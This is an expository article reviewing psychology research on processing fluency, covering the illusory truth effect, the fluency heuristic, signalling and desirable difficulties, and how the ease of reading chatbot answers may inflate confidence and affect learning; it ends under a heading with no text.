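# How the Ease of Reading and Getting AI Answers Affects Learning and Judgment

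## What is processing fluency, and in what ways is an AI answer easy?

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to take in, understand or recall something. Psychologists began studying it in the early 1980s in research on memory, and later in research on judgments of truth, liking, trust and risk. They study it because people treat this ease as evidence about things it may have little to do with. The research now also applies to large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer questions in ordinary language. Their answers are usually clear, complete and ready within seconds.

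Suppose a student asks a chatbot how a zipper works. It replies that each side has a row of small teeth. The slider has a Y-shaped channel inside, and pulling it up brings the two rows together at an angle, so each tooth drops into a gap on the other side. When the slider is pulled down, a wedge inside it pries the rows apart. The reply is correct, takes half a minute to read, and leaves her feeling that she knows how a zipper works.

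She may be right, but people often believe they can explain how a zipper works until they try, a mistake psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. The psychologist Matthew Fisher, working with Goddu and Keil, used the zipper question in experiments on internet search. He reports that searching led people to mistake information they could look up for their own knowledge.

### Kinds of ease, and how researchers produce and measure them

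Reber and Greifeneder (2017), in *Processing Fluency in Education*, define fluency as a feeling and sort it by the mental operation that feels easy or hard. Perceptual fluency is ease of seeing or hearing, such as when the student's screen shows dark letters on a white background. Conceptual fluency is ease of grasping meaning, which the reply supports by using words she knows and explaining the parts in the order in which they act. Retrieval fluency is ease of bringing something to mind, as when a friend asks about zippers the next day and she immediately remembers "teeth" and "slider". Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025), in *Fluency shapes evaluations*, instead include retrieval from memory in conceptual fluency.

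To separate ease from content, experimenters try to keep the message the same and vary how it is presented. They print a sentence in high or low contrast, use a plain or ornate font, or show a statement once to some people and several times to others. They also vary the wording. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* describes an experiment in which some participants read a science message with jargon and others read one with simpler words. To vary how easily people retrieve information, researchers change how many examples they ask for, since a few are easier to recall than a dozen. Some of these methods isolate ease better than others. Changing the contrast leaves the words the same, but replacing jargon can shift the meaning, and repetition also gives people more time with the material.

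Most researchers then ask for a rating, often on a single scale from "difficult" to "easy". Others time how fast people read or respond. Timing one stage of processing can miss part of the overall feeling of ease, even though it looks more objective than a rating. Reber and Greifeneder point to evidence that the speed of detecting a thing and the speed of identifying it vary independently, while both contribute to that feeling. People may also recognise a familiar face very quickly without any sense of ease, and Winkielman and colleagues argue that such "unfelt" fluency still affects how they evaluate the face. Asking people to rate how easy a text was can make them notice why it was easy, so the rating has to come after the judgment being studied.

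Ease is also relative, and its effects tend to be stronger when each person gets both easy and hard items than when each person gets only one kind. *Relative Processing Fluency* (Wänke and Hansen, 2015) reviews this pattern. Chatbot replies are nearly all clear, so a student who reads little else may come to expect that clarity. Experiments that mix easy and hard sentences would then overstate its effect on her.

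### From a feeling of ease to a judgment

The main explanation of how ease enters judgment is feelings-as-information theory, which Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore first developed for moods. On this theory people use their feelings as they would use any other information. For the student, the process runs as follows:

1. Reading the reply goes smoothly, and she feels the smoothness.
2. She does not know where the feeling comes from. The text may read easily because the sentences are short, because the print is large, because she is rested, or because she already understood half of it. People are more sensitive to their feelings than to the sources of those feelings.
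3. A question comes up, and it brings to mind a folk rule about what ease means. If she wonders whether she has met this explanation before, ease suggests that she has. If she wonders whether it is true, ease suggests that it is. If she wonders whether she understands zippers, ease suggests that she does.
4. She answers with the help of the feeling, unless she traces it to something that has no bearing on the question. A reader who realises that a text was hard only because of its font stops holding the difficulty against the content.

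The folk rules are mostly sound. People find familiar text easier to read, and they recall more about subjects they know well. They go wrong when they apply a rule to ease that has some other cause.

Reber and Greifeneder describe the classic demonstration, which Schwarz and colleagues published in 1991. Participants recalled either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, then rated their own assertiveness. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence of assertiveness, yet they rated themselves as less assertive because finding twelve examples was hard. The effect depended on how participants explained the difficulty, which no longer lowered their ratings when the researchers gave them reason to doubt that it meant anything about them.

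The same feeling can support opposite conclusions, depending on what people think it means. In an experiment by Winkielman and Schwarz, participants recalled either four childhood events, which is easy, or twelve, which is hard. The experimenters told some of them that trouble recalling childhood means nothing bad happened. In this group, those who recalled twelve events described their childhoods as happier than those who recalled four. The result reversed among participants who were told that such trouble is a sign of something bad. Similarly, a clear AI answer need not make everyone feel knowledgeable, because one student may take the ease as a sign of understanding and another as a sign of having skipped the work.

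People also rely more on the feeling when they are distracted or have little at stake, and more on the content when the topic matters to them personally. Most of the evidence for this comes from recall tasks like the assertiveness study, so it is a reasonable guess that the same applies to reading a chatbot's reply.

Researchers also disagree about whether all kinds of ease have the same effects. In an influential 2009 review, Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer argued that many sources of ease affect judgment in similar ways. Wänke and Undorf (2024), in *The Divided Tribes of Fluency*, challenge this with evidence that conceptual fluency affects judgments of truth more than perceptual fluency does, while perceptual fluency has the greater effect on judgments of beauty. If they are right, experiments with fonts and contrast are a poor guide to the effects of AI text, which is easy mainly because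 its meaning is easy to grasp.

Judging by ease sometimes works. People who use the fluency heuristic judge that whichever option they recall or process more easily ranks higher on the quality in question. For example, they guess that the city whose name comes to mind faster is larger. *Fluency Heuristic* (Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues, 2008) found in four experiments that ease of retrieval can indicate real-world quantities. People hear more about large cities, so they recall those names faster. The heuristic depends on such a link between ease and the quality being judged, but a chatbot can write as smoothly about a mechanism when its explanation is wrong as when it is right.

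### What the student can do now and what she can do later

A minute after reading, the student could probably repeat the explanation. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, would call this "performance", which is what people can do during practice or immediately after it. They reserve "learning" for relatively permanent changes that support retention and transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020) define retention as keeping knowledge or skill over weeks, months and years, and transfer as applying it in situations unlike the original one. The student would show retention by still being able to explain the zipper next month, and transfer by working out that a jacket keeps coming open because its worn slider no longer presses the teeth together.

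The distinction between learning and performance goes back to experiments with rats. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1930 study in which Tolman and Honzik put three groups of rats in a maze daily for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and one found food only from day 11. Until then, the delayed group made as many errors as the group that never got food. Once the food appeared, its errors dropped at once to about the level of the group that had always been fed. The delayed group had been learning the maze all along, but its performance hadn't shown it. Performance can also improve without lasting learning. In *Unwanted Ease*, Kaminske gives the example of cramming, which leads to higher scores than spaced study on an immediate test but lower scores on a delayed one. With a chatbot the gap can be wider still, since a student can hand in a perfect account of the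 zipper that she hasn't read.

A person's estimate of how much she has learned or will remember is called a judgment of learning. She cannot make it by inspecting her memory directly. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of research on self-assessment, describes the prevailing view that people infer what they know from cues, such as how much comes to mind, whether or not it is right. This inference usually works, but on some very hard questions, where the most common answer is wrong, more confident answers are less likely to be correct.

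Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If the student is 80 per cent sure of each of fifty answers, she is well calibrated when about forty are correct. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) reports a case of poor calibration, in which an ordinary chatbot produced high perceived understanding but the lowest measured learning of the designs compared.

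Asking the chatbot is a form of cognitive offloading, which means letting a tool do mental work that one would otherwise do oneself. The term doesn't imply harm, since *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) includes acts as small as setting a phone reminder or tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. Fan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction*, are more worried about what they call metacognitive offloading, where the learner also hands over the planning, checking and evaluating. A student does this when she lets the chatbot decide whether her explanation of the zipper is good enough. Fan, Yan and colleagues suggest that fluent work produced with AI then leads people to overestimate their own competence.

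### Easy wording, easy access and easy completion

The zipper answer is easy in three ways. The wording is plain. The student found the information without searching or comparing sources. And if her teacher asked for a written explanation, the chatbot has already written one. These can occur separately and carry different risks, though most discussions of AI and learning don't distinguish them.

Easy wording should mainly affect judgment. The student may overrate her grasp of the mechanism, or believe a false claim about the slider because it reads well. This doesn't imply that she will remember less, and a clear explanation may well help her remember more. To test the effect fairly, researchers need a comparison group that reads the same facts from the same chatbot in clumsier or more technical prose. Neither group should search or get any other help.

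Easy access takes away a different set of activities. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes an ordinary web search, in which students choose keywords, inspect the results, open pages and compare sources. A student who skips these steps may never find out that many zippers have continuous coils instead of the separate teeth she pictures, or that two sites' diagrams contradict each other. She risks shallower knowledge and has fewer chances to notice errors. To test the effect of easy access, a study should compare people who get an AI answer with people who reach the same facts through links. Melumad and Yun (2025) made this comparison in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, with seven experiments and 10,462 participants. They argue that people risk shallower knowledge from an LLM's summary, even when the core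 facts are the same, because they no longer discover and combine the sources themselves.

The evidence fits poorly with the idea that easy access also inflates confidence. Melumad writes that getting a polished synthesis "feels like effortless learning", yet participants who had the summaries reported shallower knowledge. In *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023), people who searched for explanations rated their explanatory ability higher than people who only read the same explanations. So searching can itself raise confidence, and a tool that removes it might leave people less sure of themselves. It is uncertain how far this applies to chatbots, because their users still have to ask for something.

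When AI makes a task easy to complete, the concern is that the student doesn't practise the skill. *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* argues that when a student asks ChatGPT to explain a concept, the system does the generating, elaborating and synthesising that the student should be practising. Some of that effort may be a desirable difficulty, meaning a condition that makes practice slower or harder but improves later memory or use. In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) compare the AI user to someone who takes a chairlift to a summit that others reach on foot. They grant that washing machines and power steering save effort with little loss, but argue that AI differs because it removes useful struggle along with tedium. They don't test this argument experimentally, and it depends on the student's goal, since a student who only wants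 to fix her jacket loses nothing by letting the chatbot explain the zipper. An experiment could have one group write the explanation themselves and another let the chatbot write it. Both groups would read the same source text beforehand and take a test without AI some weeks later.

A study that compares students who have ChatGPT with students who do not changes all three kinds of ease at once. It usually also changes how long students spend, since searching and writing take longer than reading a reply. If the ChatGPT group does worse on a later test, the result may help a school decide whether to allow the tool, but it gives little idea of what to change in it. For example, if students did worse because they no longer did the writing themselves, making the tool's prose harder to read would not help.

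We also need to distinguish three possible effects of ease. It may make people feel they understand more than they can actually explain. It may lower retention, which only a delayed test without the tool can show. It may also lower scrutiny and independent reasoning, so that people accept an AI's answer when it is wrong (overreliance) and reason less well when they work alone.

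## Does text that is easy to read seem truer, and is ease a good guide to truth?

People are more likely to believe a statement they have come across before. This is called the truth effect, or the illusory truth effect, and nearly fifty years of experiments support it. The usual explanation is processing fluency, which means that a statement is easier to read the second time and readers take that ease as a sign of truth. If so, anything else that makes a statement easier to read should also make it seem truer. Researchers have tested this with clearer colours and rhyme, but the evidence for those is weaker.

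### Repeated statements

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, first demonstrated that repetition makes statements seem truer. They collected 60 plausible statements about subjects such as politics, sports and the arts that most college students would not know to be true or false. One true statement was that lithium is the lightest of all metals, and one false statement was that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947 (it was founded in 1949). In three sessions two weeks apart, participants rated how certain they were that each statement was true or false. Only some of the statements appeared in every session. Participants became more confident that these repeated statements were true, including the false ones, while their ratings of the others did not change.

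In a 2010 meta-analysis of 51 studies, Dechêne and colleagues found that repeating statements made them seem truer. The effect was 0.39 standard deviations when researchers compared ratings of the same statements before and after repetition, and 0.50 when they compared repeated statements with new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. Small studies tend to report larger effects, and after correcting for this they estimated the effect at 0.37 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), which they call small. It varied a good deal between studies, depending among other things on the type of statement, how long people first saw it and what the experimenters asked them to do with it.

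*The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl in which 71 students judged 120 difficult statements, half of them true. The students had read 60 of the statements half an hour earlier, and they called 59 per cent of those true. If repetition had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50 per cent.

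People sometimes believe a repeated statement because they remember hearing it and assume there must be something to it, but this doesn't fully explain why repetition makes statements seem truer. In a 1992 study by Begg and colleagues, participants heard some statements from a man and some from a woman, and the experimenters told them that one of the two speakers always said false things. Participants later rated that speaker's statements as truer than statements they had never heard. They had apparently forgotten who said what, and Begg and colleagues concluded that the statements seemed truer because having heard them before made them easier to process.

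### Clear colours and rhymes

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied how easy statements were to see without repeating them. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stand out against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to see. The students called statements true more often when the colour was easy to see. Reber and Schwarz concluded that any variable that makes processing feel easier is likely to make a statement seem truer. Much of the later literature on fluency builds on that conclusion.

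An experiment with rhyme seemed to support the idea that text feels truer when it is easy to read. In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) asked people how accurately unfamiliar aphorisms described human behaviour. They had collected 30 rhyming aphorisms and written a second version of each by replacing the last word with a synonym, according to The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*. "Caution and measure will win you treasure" became "Caution and measure will win you riches". People judged the rhyming versions more accurate, but the advantage shrank when the experimenters cautioned them to separate a saying's poetry from its content.

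It is less clear that ease was the reason. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) found that people rated the rhyming and plain versions as equally easy to comprehend, but judged the rhyming ones more accurate. Perhaps rhyme helps in some way that comprehension ratings don't measure. Or perhaps people associate rhyme with proverbs, and proverbs with wisdom.

The evidence on colour has weakened more directly. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tried to replicate a 2008 study by Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke, in which high contrast made statements seem truer, especially after a run of statements that were harder to see. They ran two online studies, one of them preregistered, with its hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. They varied how many low-contrast or high-contrast statements appeared in a row, and in one condition they added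 a step to calibrate the colours. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, which suggests they were easier to read, but did not rate them as truer, even when an easy statement came unexpectedly after harder ones. After combining their results with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

These null results are hard to dismiss because the difference in reading speed shows that the manipulation worked. Contrast may still matter in some cases, since other recent experiments have found a small effect.

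### Why repetition holds up better than contrast

Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, varied repetition and contrast in the same experiment. Participants first read 28 trivia statements and rated how interesting each one was. They then saw 56 statements, half new and half restating facts they had already read. The experimenters reworded the repeated statements so that only the content was familiar. For example, "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" became "Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to in his journeys". Half of the new statements and half of the repeated ones appeared in high contrast, and the rest in low contrast. Some participants rated how true each statement was on a six-point scale, and others rated how pretty it looked.

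| Average rating (1 to 6), first experiment | Truth | Beauty |
|---|---|---|
| High contrast | 4.36 | 4.44 |
| Low contrast | 4.26 | 3.44 |
| Difference made by contrast | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Difference made by repeated content | 0.43 | none detected |

In a second experiment, 102 people learned which rating to give only after the statement had vanished. The pattern was similar, with repetition raising truth ratings by 0.82 points and contrast by 0.24. Vogel and colleagues infer that people judge truth by how easily they grasp a statement's meaning, and beauty by how easily they see the statement, because truth concerns meaning and beauty concerns appearance. They add that contrast may matter more when people have no better cue, as in most of the earlier studies. An effect as small as a tenth of a point would also be easy to miss, which may partly explain why laboratories get different results.

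Repetition also does more than make reading easier, which is presumably all that colour contrast does. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* treats each judgment as a gradual build-up of evidence towards "true" or "false" and uses response times to separate the stages. People read repeated statements faster. Repetition also made them more inclined to answer "true", and when the analysis included reading time, evidence for "true" built up faster.

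Some psychologists doubt that ease makes text seem truer at all. Unkelbach and Rom had participants read the false statement "Othello was the last opera of Verdi" and later judge "Falstaff was the last opera of Verdi", which is true. The earlier sentence made people respond faster to the later one but believe it less. On their account, people judge a statement by whether it fits the connections already in memory, and repetition makes a statement seem truer because it creates those connections. Vogel and colleagues reply that response times mix the ease of seeing a sentence with the ease of grasping it, called conceptual fluency, and that conceptual fluency consists of fitting a statement into memory. This reply keeps a role for ease, but if conceptual fluency simply means fitting what one already remembers, the two theories become difficult to tell apart by experiment.

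The results on reworded claims are the most useful part of these studies for understanding AI answers. A chatbot seldom repeats a sentence word for word, but it often makes a claim early in a reply and rewords it in the summary. A user who asks follow-up questions may see the same claim several times. This repetition could make the claim more believable even if the prose were plain, but the evidence gives little reason to think that a cleaner font or a better screen would make it much more believable.

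### Why mixing easy and hard items makes the effect larger

People notice ease mainly when it differs from what they expected. In a 1998 memory experiment by Whittlesea and Williams, participants read three kinds of letter strings: ordinary words, made-up words that are easy to pronounce, such as HENSION, and made-up words that are hard to pronounce, such as STOFWUS. Later they saw old and new strings and said which ones they had seen before. They most often mistook new strings for old ones when the strings were like HENSION, even though they read ordinary words faster, so ease alone cannot explain the feeling of familiarity. Readers expect a real word to be easy, but when a meaningless string turns out to be easy, they have no ready explanation and take the ease for familiarity.

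In a list that mixes easy and hard statements, each easy one stands out against its neighbours. The idea that ease has more effect when it is surprising fits the research on memory and repetition better than the research on colour, where Aktepe and Heck looked for an effect of surprise and found none. If the idea does apply to AI text, we would expect a smooth answer to be most persuasive to a student who has just been reading a dense textbook.

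### When ease is a good guide

Relying on ease can be sensible. The clearest case is the fluency heuristic, which people use when they guess that the city they recall faster is the larger one. Schooler and Hertwig set out the heuristic in 2005 with a computer model of memory and argued that it works partly because people forget. If every name came to mind equally fast, people couldn't use speed to judge which city is larger.

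Hertwig and colleagues also measured how quickly people recognised names from five groups: large American cities, German companies, recording artists, highly paid athletes and the world's richest people. Recognition speed tracked population, revenue, sales, pay or wealth to some extent in every group, but only weakly for companies and artists. People were quite good at telling which of two names they had recognised faster when the difference exceeded a tenth of a second. In two-thirds to three-quarters of the choices where the heuristic applied, they picked the name they had recognised faster, as it predicts.

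Ease can also be a poor guide to the facts. For example, news reports cover far more homicides than deaths from stomach cancer, but stomach cancer killed about five times as many people in the late 1970s, when Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to compare the two. People can correct for a misleading source of familiarity if they know about it. Oppenheimer found that when people know a place is famous for something other than its size, as Chernobyl is for its nuclear accident, they do not assume it is large merely because they recognise its name.

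Reber and Unkelbach argue that people are justified in using ease as a cue to truth. The height of the Great Pyramid has one correct figure and many possible wrong ones, so a person should come across the correct figure more often than any particular wrong one, unless a specific error has spread widely. Most speakers also try to say what they believe. A statement that feels familiar is therefore more likely to be true.

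If people learn from experience that ease goes with truth, they should be able to learn the opposite. Unkelbach (2007) tested this in *Reversing the Truth Effect*. In a training phase, participants judged statements with obvious answers, such as "A day has 24 hours" and "Aluminium is heavier than gold". For one group, the true statements appeared in high contrast and the false ones in low contrast. For another group, this was reversed. Both groups then judged obscure claims, such as one about how cactuses reproduce. The first group called high-contrast claims true more often, as usual, but the second group called them true less often. People who had learned to distrust clear print also became suspicious of statements they had read before.

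Trust in repetition seems harder to unlearn than trust in clear print. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found that participants were slower to learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood when the training used repetition than when it used colour contrast. When a later test varied both, participants who had learned to distrust high-contrast print still trusted repeated statements. This makes sense if repeated claims are usually true in everyday life, while the colour of the print has little to do with truth.

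Larger experiments also suggest that people's response to repetition depends on their surroundings. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to argue that believing repeated statements more makes beliefs more accurate if the source is usually truthful but sometimes mistaken. In a preregistered experiment with 4,947 people, the truth effect was much smaller when most of the statements were false, and a majority of participants in that condition showed no effect. Some believed statements less after repetition. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* also supports the idea that people interpret repetition based on what it usually goes with, and counts against the idea that familiarity simply makes everything seem better.

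However, this defence shows only that trusting familiar claims is a good strategy when most claims are true, not that ease helps a reader separate true claims from false ones when she doesn't already know which are which. *Truth feels easy* tested this in five experiments with 712 people. Participants found statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false, but they found no such difference when they didn't know the answer. People therefore find what they already believe easier to read, so someone who asks a chatbot a question because she doesn't know the answer can't count on ease to tell her whether the reply is true.

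### A worked example

Bayes' theorem shows when ease is evidence and when it isn't. The chance that an easy statement is true depends on how many statements are true to begin with, and on how much more often true statements are easy than false ones:

P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a student reads 100 statements from books and websites, of which 60 are true. Careful authors tend to write more clearly, so 80 per cent of the true statements are easy to read, compared with 40 per cent of the false ones. She then asks a chatbot 100 questions, and it gets 90 right. It writes equally smoothly whether it is right or wrong, so she finds 90 per cent of both its right and wrong answers easy to read.

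| Per 100 statements (invented figures) | Books and websites | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True | 60 | 90 |
| Easy and true | 48 | 81 |
| Easy and false | 16 | 9 |
| Chance that an easy one is true | 48 of 64, or 75% | 81 of 90, or 90% |
| Chance that a hard one is true | 12 of 36, or 33% | 9 of 10, or 90% |

A statement from the books and websites is 60 per cent likely to be true overall, but 75 per cent likely if she finds it easy to read and 33 per cent likely if she finds it hard. An answer from the chatbot is 90 per cent likely to be right whether she finds it easy or hard. She has good reason to trust the chatbot, since it is more accurate than her other reading. But its ten wrong answers read as smoothly as the rest, so sorting the answers by ease would not help her find them.

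For the books and websites, the odds that a statement is true start at 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. True statements are twice as likely as false ones to be easy to read, so ease doubles the odds to 3 to 1. For the chatbot, the odds start at 9 to 1, and ease doesn't change them because true and false answers are equally likely to be easy to read. If the student knows how accurate the chatbot is but still doubles the odds when something reads easily, she ends up at 18 to 1, or about 95 per cent. She then expects five errors in every hundred easy answers when there are really ten. If she instead assumes that the chatbot is only as accurate as her other reading, the same habit takes her to 75 per cent, and she trusts it too little. The habit can therefore make people too confident or not confident enough, depending on how accurate they thought the AI was to begin with.

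Reber and Unkelbach reach a similar result in their own analysis. They consider only statements that people have met before and assume that repetition makes true and false ones equally easy. The formula then reduces to the proportion that are true. In their illustration, 90 per cent of familiar statements are true and people call 60 per cent of them true, so their judgments are right 58 per cent of the time. That beats guessing, but someone who believed every familiar statement would be right 90 per cent of the time. People do better than chance here because most of the statements they meet are true, and ease adds nothing when all the statements are equally familiar.

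A reviewer of their paper showed how much this choice of statements matters. Perhaps one in a thousand of all possible statements is true. If a third of the true ones feel easy but only one in a thousand of the false ones do, an easy statement has about a 25 per cent chance of being true. Ease would then be very strong evidence, since it raises the chance 250-fold, but the statement would still probably be false.

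Only evidence can show whether real AI errors read as smoothly as correct answers. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to rate fluent summaries, some accurate and some fabricated. When nothing indicated which claims had support, participants gave the fabrications an average of 6.28 and the accurate summaries 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This fits the chatbot column of the example. But the study did not include clumsy versions of the same summaries, so it can't show that people believed the fabrications because they were well written.

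### What happens when good writing becomes cheap

Zhang and colleagues also suggest why ease might once have been a better guide to truth than it is now. Writing clear, articulate prose used to take education and effort, so readers could infer from it that the writer was probably competent, and perhaps careful about facts as well. That inference no longer works because people can now get such prose on any subject from an AI system with almost no effort.

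The argument comes from the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but she can see something that takes able people less effort than others, such as a good application. Only able applicants then find it worth the effort, so she can infer ability from a good application even if writing one has nothing to do with the job. When everyone can produce a good application without effort, she can no longer use it to judge ability.

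Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers bid for them with a price and a written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They had an LLM score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely each addressed the particular job, and used click records to estimate how long workers spent on each.

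Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them more closely to the job, and workers with more closely tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. On jobs with budgets between $30 and $250, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting their price by $26. From March 2024, the equivalent price cut was about $15, and the score no longer predicted how well the job went. By then the website had added its own AI writing tool. Proposals written with the tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and among those written with the tool, the ones workers spent longer on scored lower.

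Employers could still see differences between proposals, and the scores varied more than before, but a better proposal no longer meant a better worker. In terms of the worked example, the factor by which a good proposal should multiply the odds had fallen towards one.

However, the study is more about tailoring than polish. Galdin and Silbert also scored the proposals for clear English, professional tone, and mentions of relevant skills and experience. They found no clear sign that employers would pay more for these qualities, even before ChatGPT. Employers cared about evidence that the applicant had read the job post, and good writing alone didn't show this because a worker could paste the same paragraph into fifty applications. The results support the general argument that a signal loses its value when it becomes easy to produce, but they give little reason to think that smooth prose was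 a valuable signal in this market before ChatGPT.

To estimate how losing written signals could affect hiring, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market before ChatGPT and simulated it without those signals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers tended to need higher pay, so employers who had little except price to judge by were less likely to hire them.

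The actual effects look milder so far. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million bids on the same website in the months around the launch of the writing tool in April 2023. The link between a tailored cover letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52 per cent. It weakened even for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which ones those were. Employers began to rely more on workers' past reviews, which probably favours established workers over newcomers. But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages, a result they regard as preliminary because their data end five months after the launch. The finding doesn't contradict the simulation, which removes the signal completely and is mainly about who gets hired.

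The employers adapted quickly. The drop appeared in the first month and was larger among those who had recently hired for the same kind of work. The employers had money at stake and could see how their jobs turned out, much as Unkelbach's participants could see which training statements were true. A student who asks a chatbot how a zipper works seldom finds out whether the answer was right. She may therefore take longer to stop treating good prose as a sign of a good answer, though none of these studies tested that.

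Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues use "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible language stands in for judgment. Sapienza University's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models* describes the experiments behind the idea, which the team published in 2025. Six language models and a group of people, including experts, rated the credibility of hundreds of news sites. The models' ratings resembled the experts', but the researchers concluded that the models relied on keywords and other verbal signs of reputation or ideology, without weighing the content as a person would. On this view, a model's explanation of its rating is more plausible text, not the reasoning that produced the rating.

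The conclusion about how models judge applies to the six models tested and may not hold for newer ones. The experiments also compared how models and people evaluate news sites, and did not test whether reading AI answers gives people an illusion of knowledge. The finding about people is more relevant to that question, because they relied partly on rhetoric and style when deciding which sources to believe, and an LLM can supply both whether or not its facts are right.

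## Which difficulties improve learning, and which only get in the way?

Easy text can mislead people about what is true, but making text harder doesn't necessarily help them learn. Some difficulties do improve later memory. People remember more if they recall material instead of rereading it, and if they spread their practice over several days. Other difficulties, such as an awkward font, usually add effort with no benefit. Robert and Elizabeth Bjork, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, published the best-known explanation of the difference in 1992.

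### Storage strength and retrieval strength

Bjork and Bjork, in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction*, describe every item in memory by two strengths. Storage strength is how well a person has learned the item and how richly it connects to other things she knows. Retrieval strength is how easily she can recall it now, given the cues around her. The address where she has lived for years is high on both. The address of a shop she first visited this morning has high retrieval strength today but little storage strength. The name of her best friend from primary school may have high storage strength even if she can't recall it after decades without contact.

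According to the theory that distinguishes retrieval strength from storage strength, a student's performance just after reading a chatbot's explanation reflects only retrieval strength, which is how easily she can recall the explanation at that moment. What she has learned depends largely on storage strength, which is how firmly the explanation is established in her memory.

The two strengths change according to different rules:

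- Studying or recalling an item adds to its storage strength, and nothing takes storage strength away. People relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, which suggests that something remains.
- Studying or recalling an item also raises its retrieval strength, but this falls again as time passes and cues change. It falls more slowly, and recovers faster, when storage strength is high.
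- Recalling an item raises both strengths more than restudying it does.
- The higher the retrieval strength at the time, the less storage strength a person gains by studying or recalling the item.

The last rule is surprising because it means that some forgetting helps people learn. Bjork and Bjork (2019), in *Forgetting as the friend of learning*, suggest that difficult recall exercises the processes a person will need later. When the answer is still in her mind, she can produce it without using those processes.

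Psychologists can't observe storage strength directly, so they infer it from later tests. Parts of the theory also have less support than others. The 1992 version held that people lose access to a memory because they learn and practise other things, and that time alone doesn't cause the loss. The researcher Andy Matuschak points out in *Loss of retrieval strength may be a function of competition* that the Bjorks offered no empirical support for this claim in that version. The advice to space and test doesn't depend on the claim, since retrieval strength falls between sessions whatever the cause.

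### One fact, reread or recalled

*Prior episodic learning and the efficacy of retrieval practice*, a paper on why recall helps, uses the fact that mitochondria are the powerhouse of the cell as an example. Suppose a student reads this fact on Monday and rereads it a minute later. Its retrieval strength is already close to its maximum, so the second reading adds almost nothing to storage, and she may have forgotten it by the following Monday.

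Suppose instead that she waits until Wednesday to ask herself, "What is the powerhouse of the cell?" She has to search for the answer, and may remember a diagram of an oval with folds inside, then a long word beginning with "m", and finally the word itself. Because retrieval strength had dropped, this success adds a lot to storage strength, and she will forget the answer more slowly. If she can't find the word, she gains little unless she looks it up.

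An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. R is a learner's chance of recalling the answer, a rough stand-in for retrieval strength. A successful recall adds 10 × (1 − R) units of storage strength, and rereading adds half as much. A test without feedback helps only when the learner recalls the answer, so its average gain is 10 × R × (1 − R).

| Chance of recall (R) | Reread | Test without feedback | Test, then see the answer after a failure |
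|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 0.9 | 4.95 |

When she has a 90 per cent chance of recalling the answer, nothing she does adds much. A test without feedback is most useful at 50 per cent, where recall is hard but still succeeds half the time. At 10 per cent she nearly always fails, and rereading would help her more. Seeing the answer after a failure removes most of that problem. The figures in the last column may even be too low, because they are calculated as if a failed attempt had no value in itself. Bjork and Bjork cite evidence that trying and failing improves memory for an answer seen afterwards.

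### Rereading wins after five minutes and loses after a week

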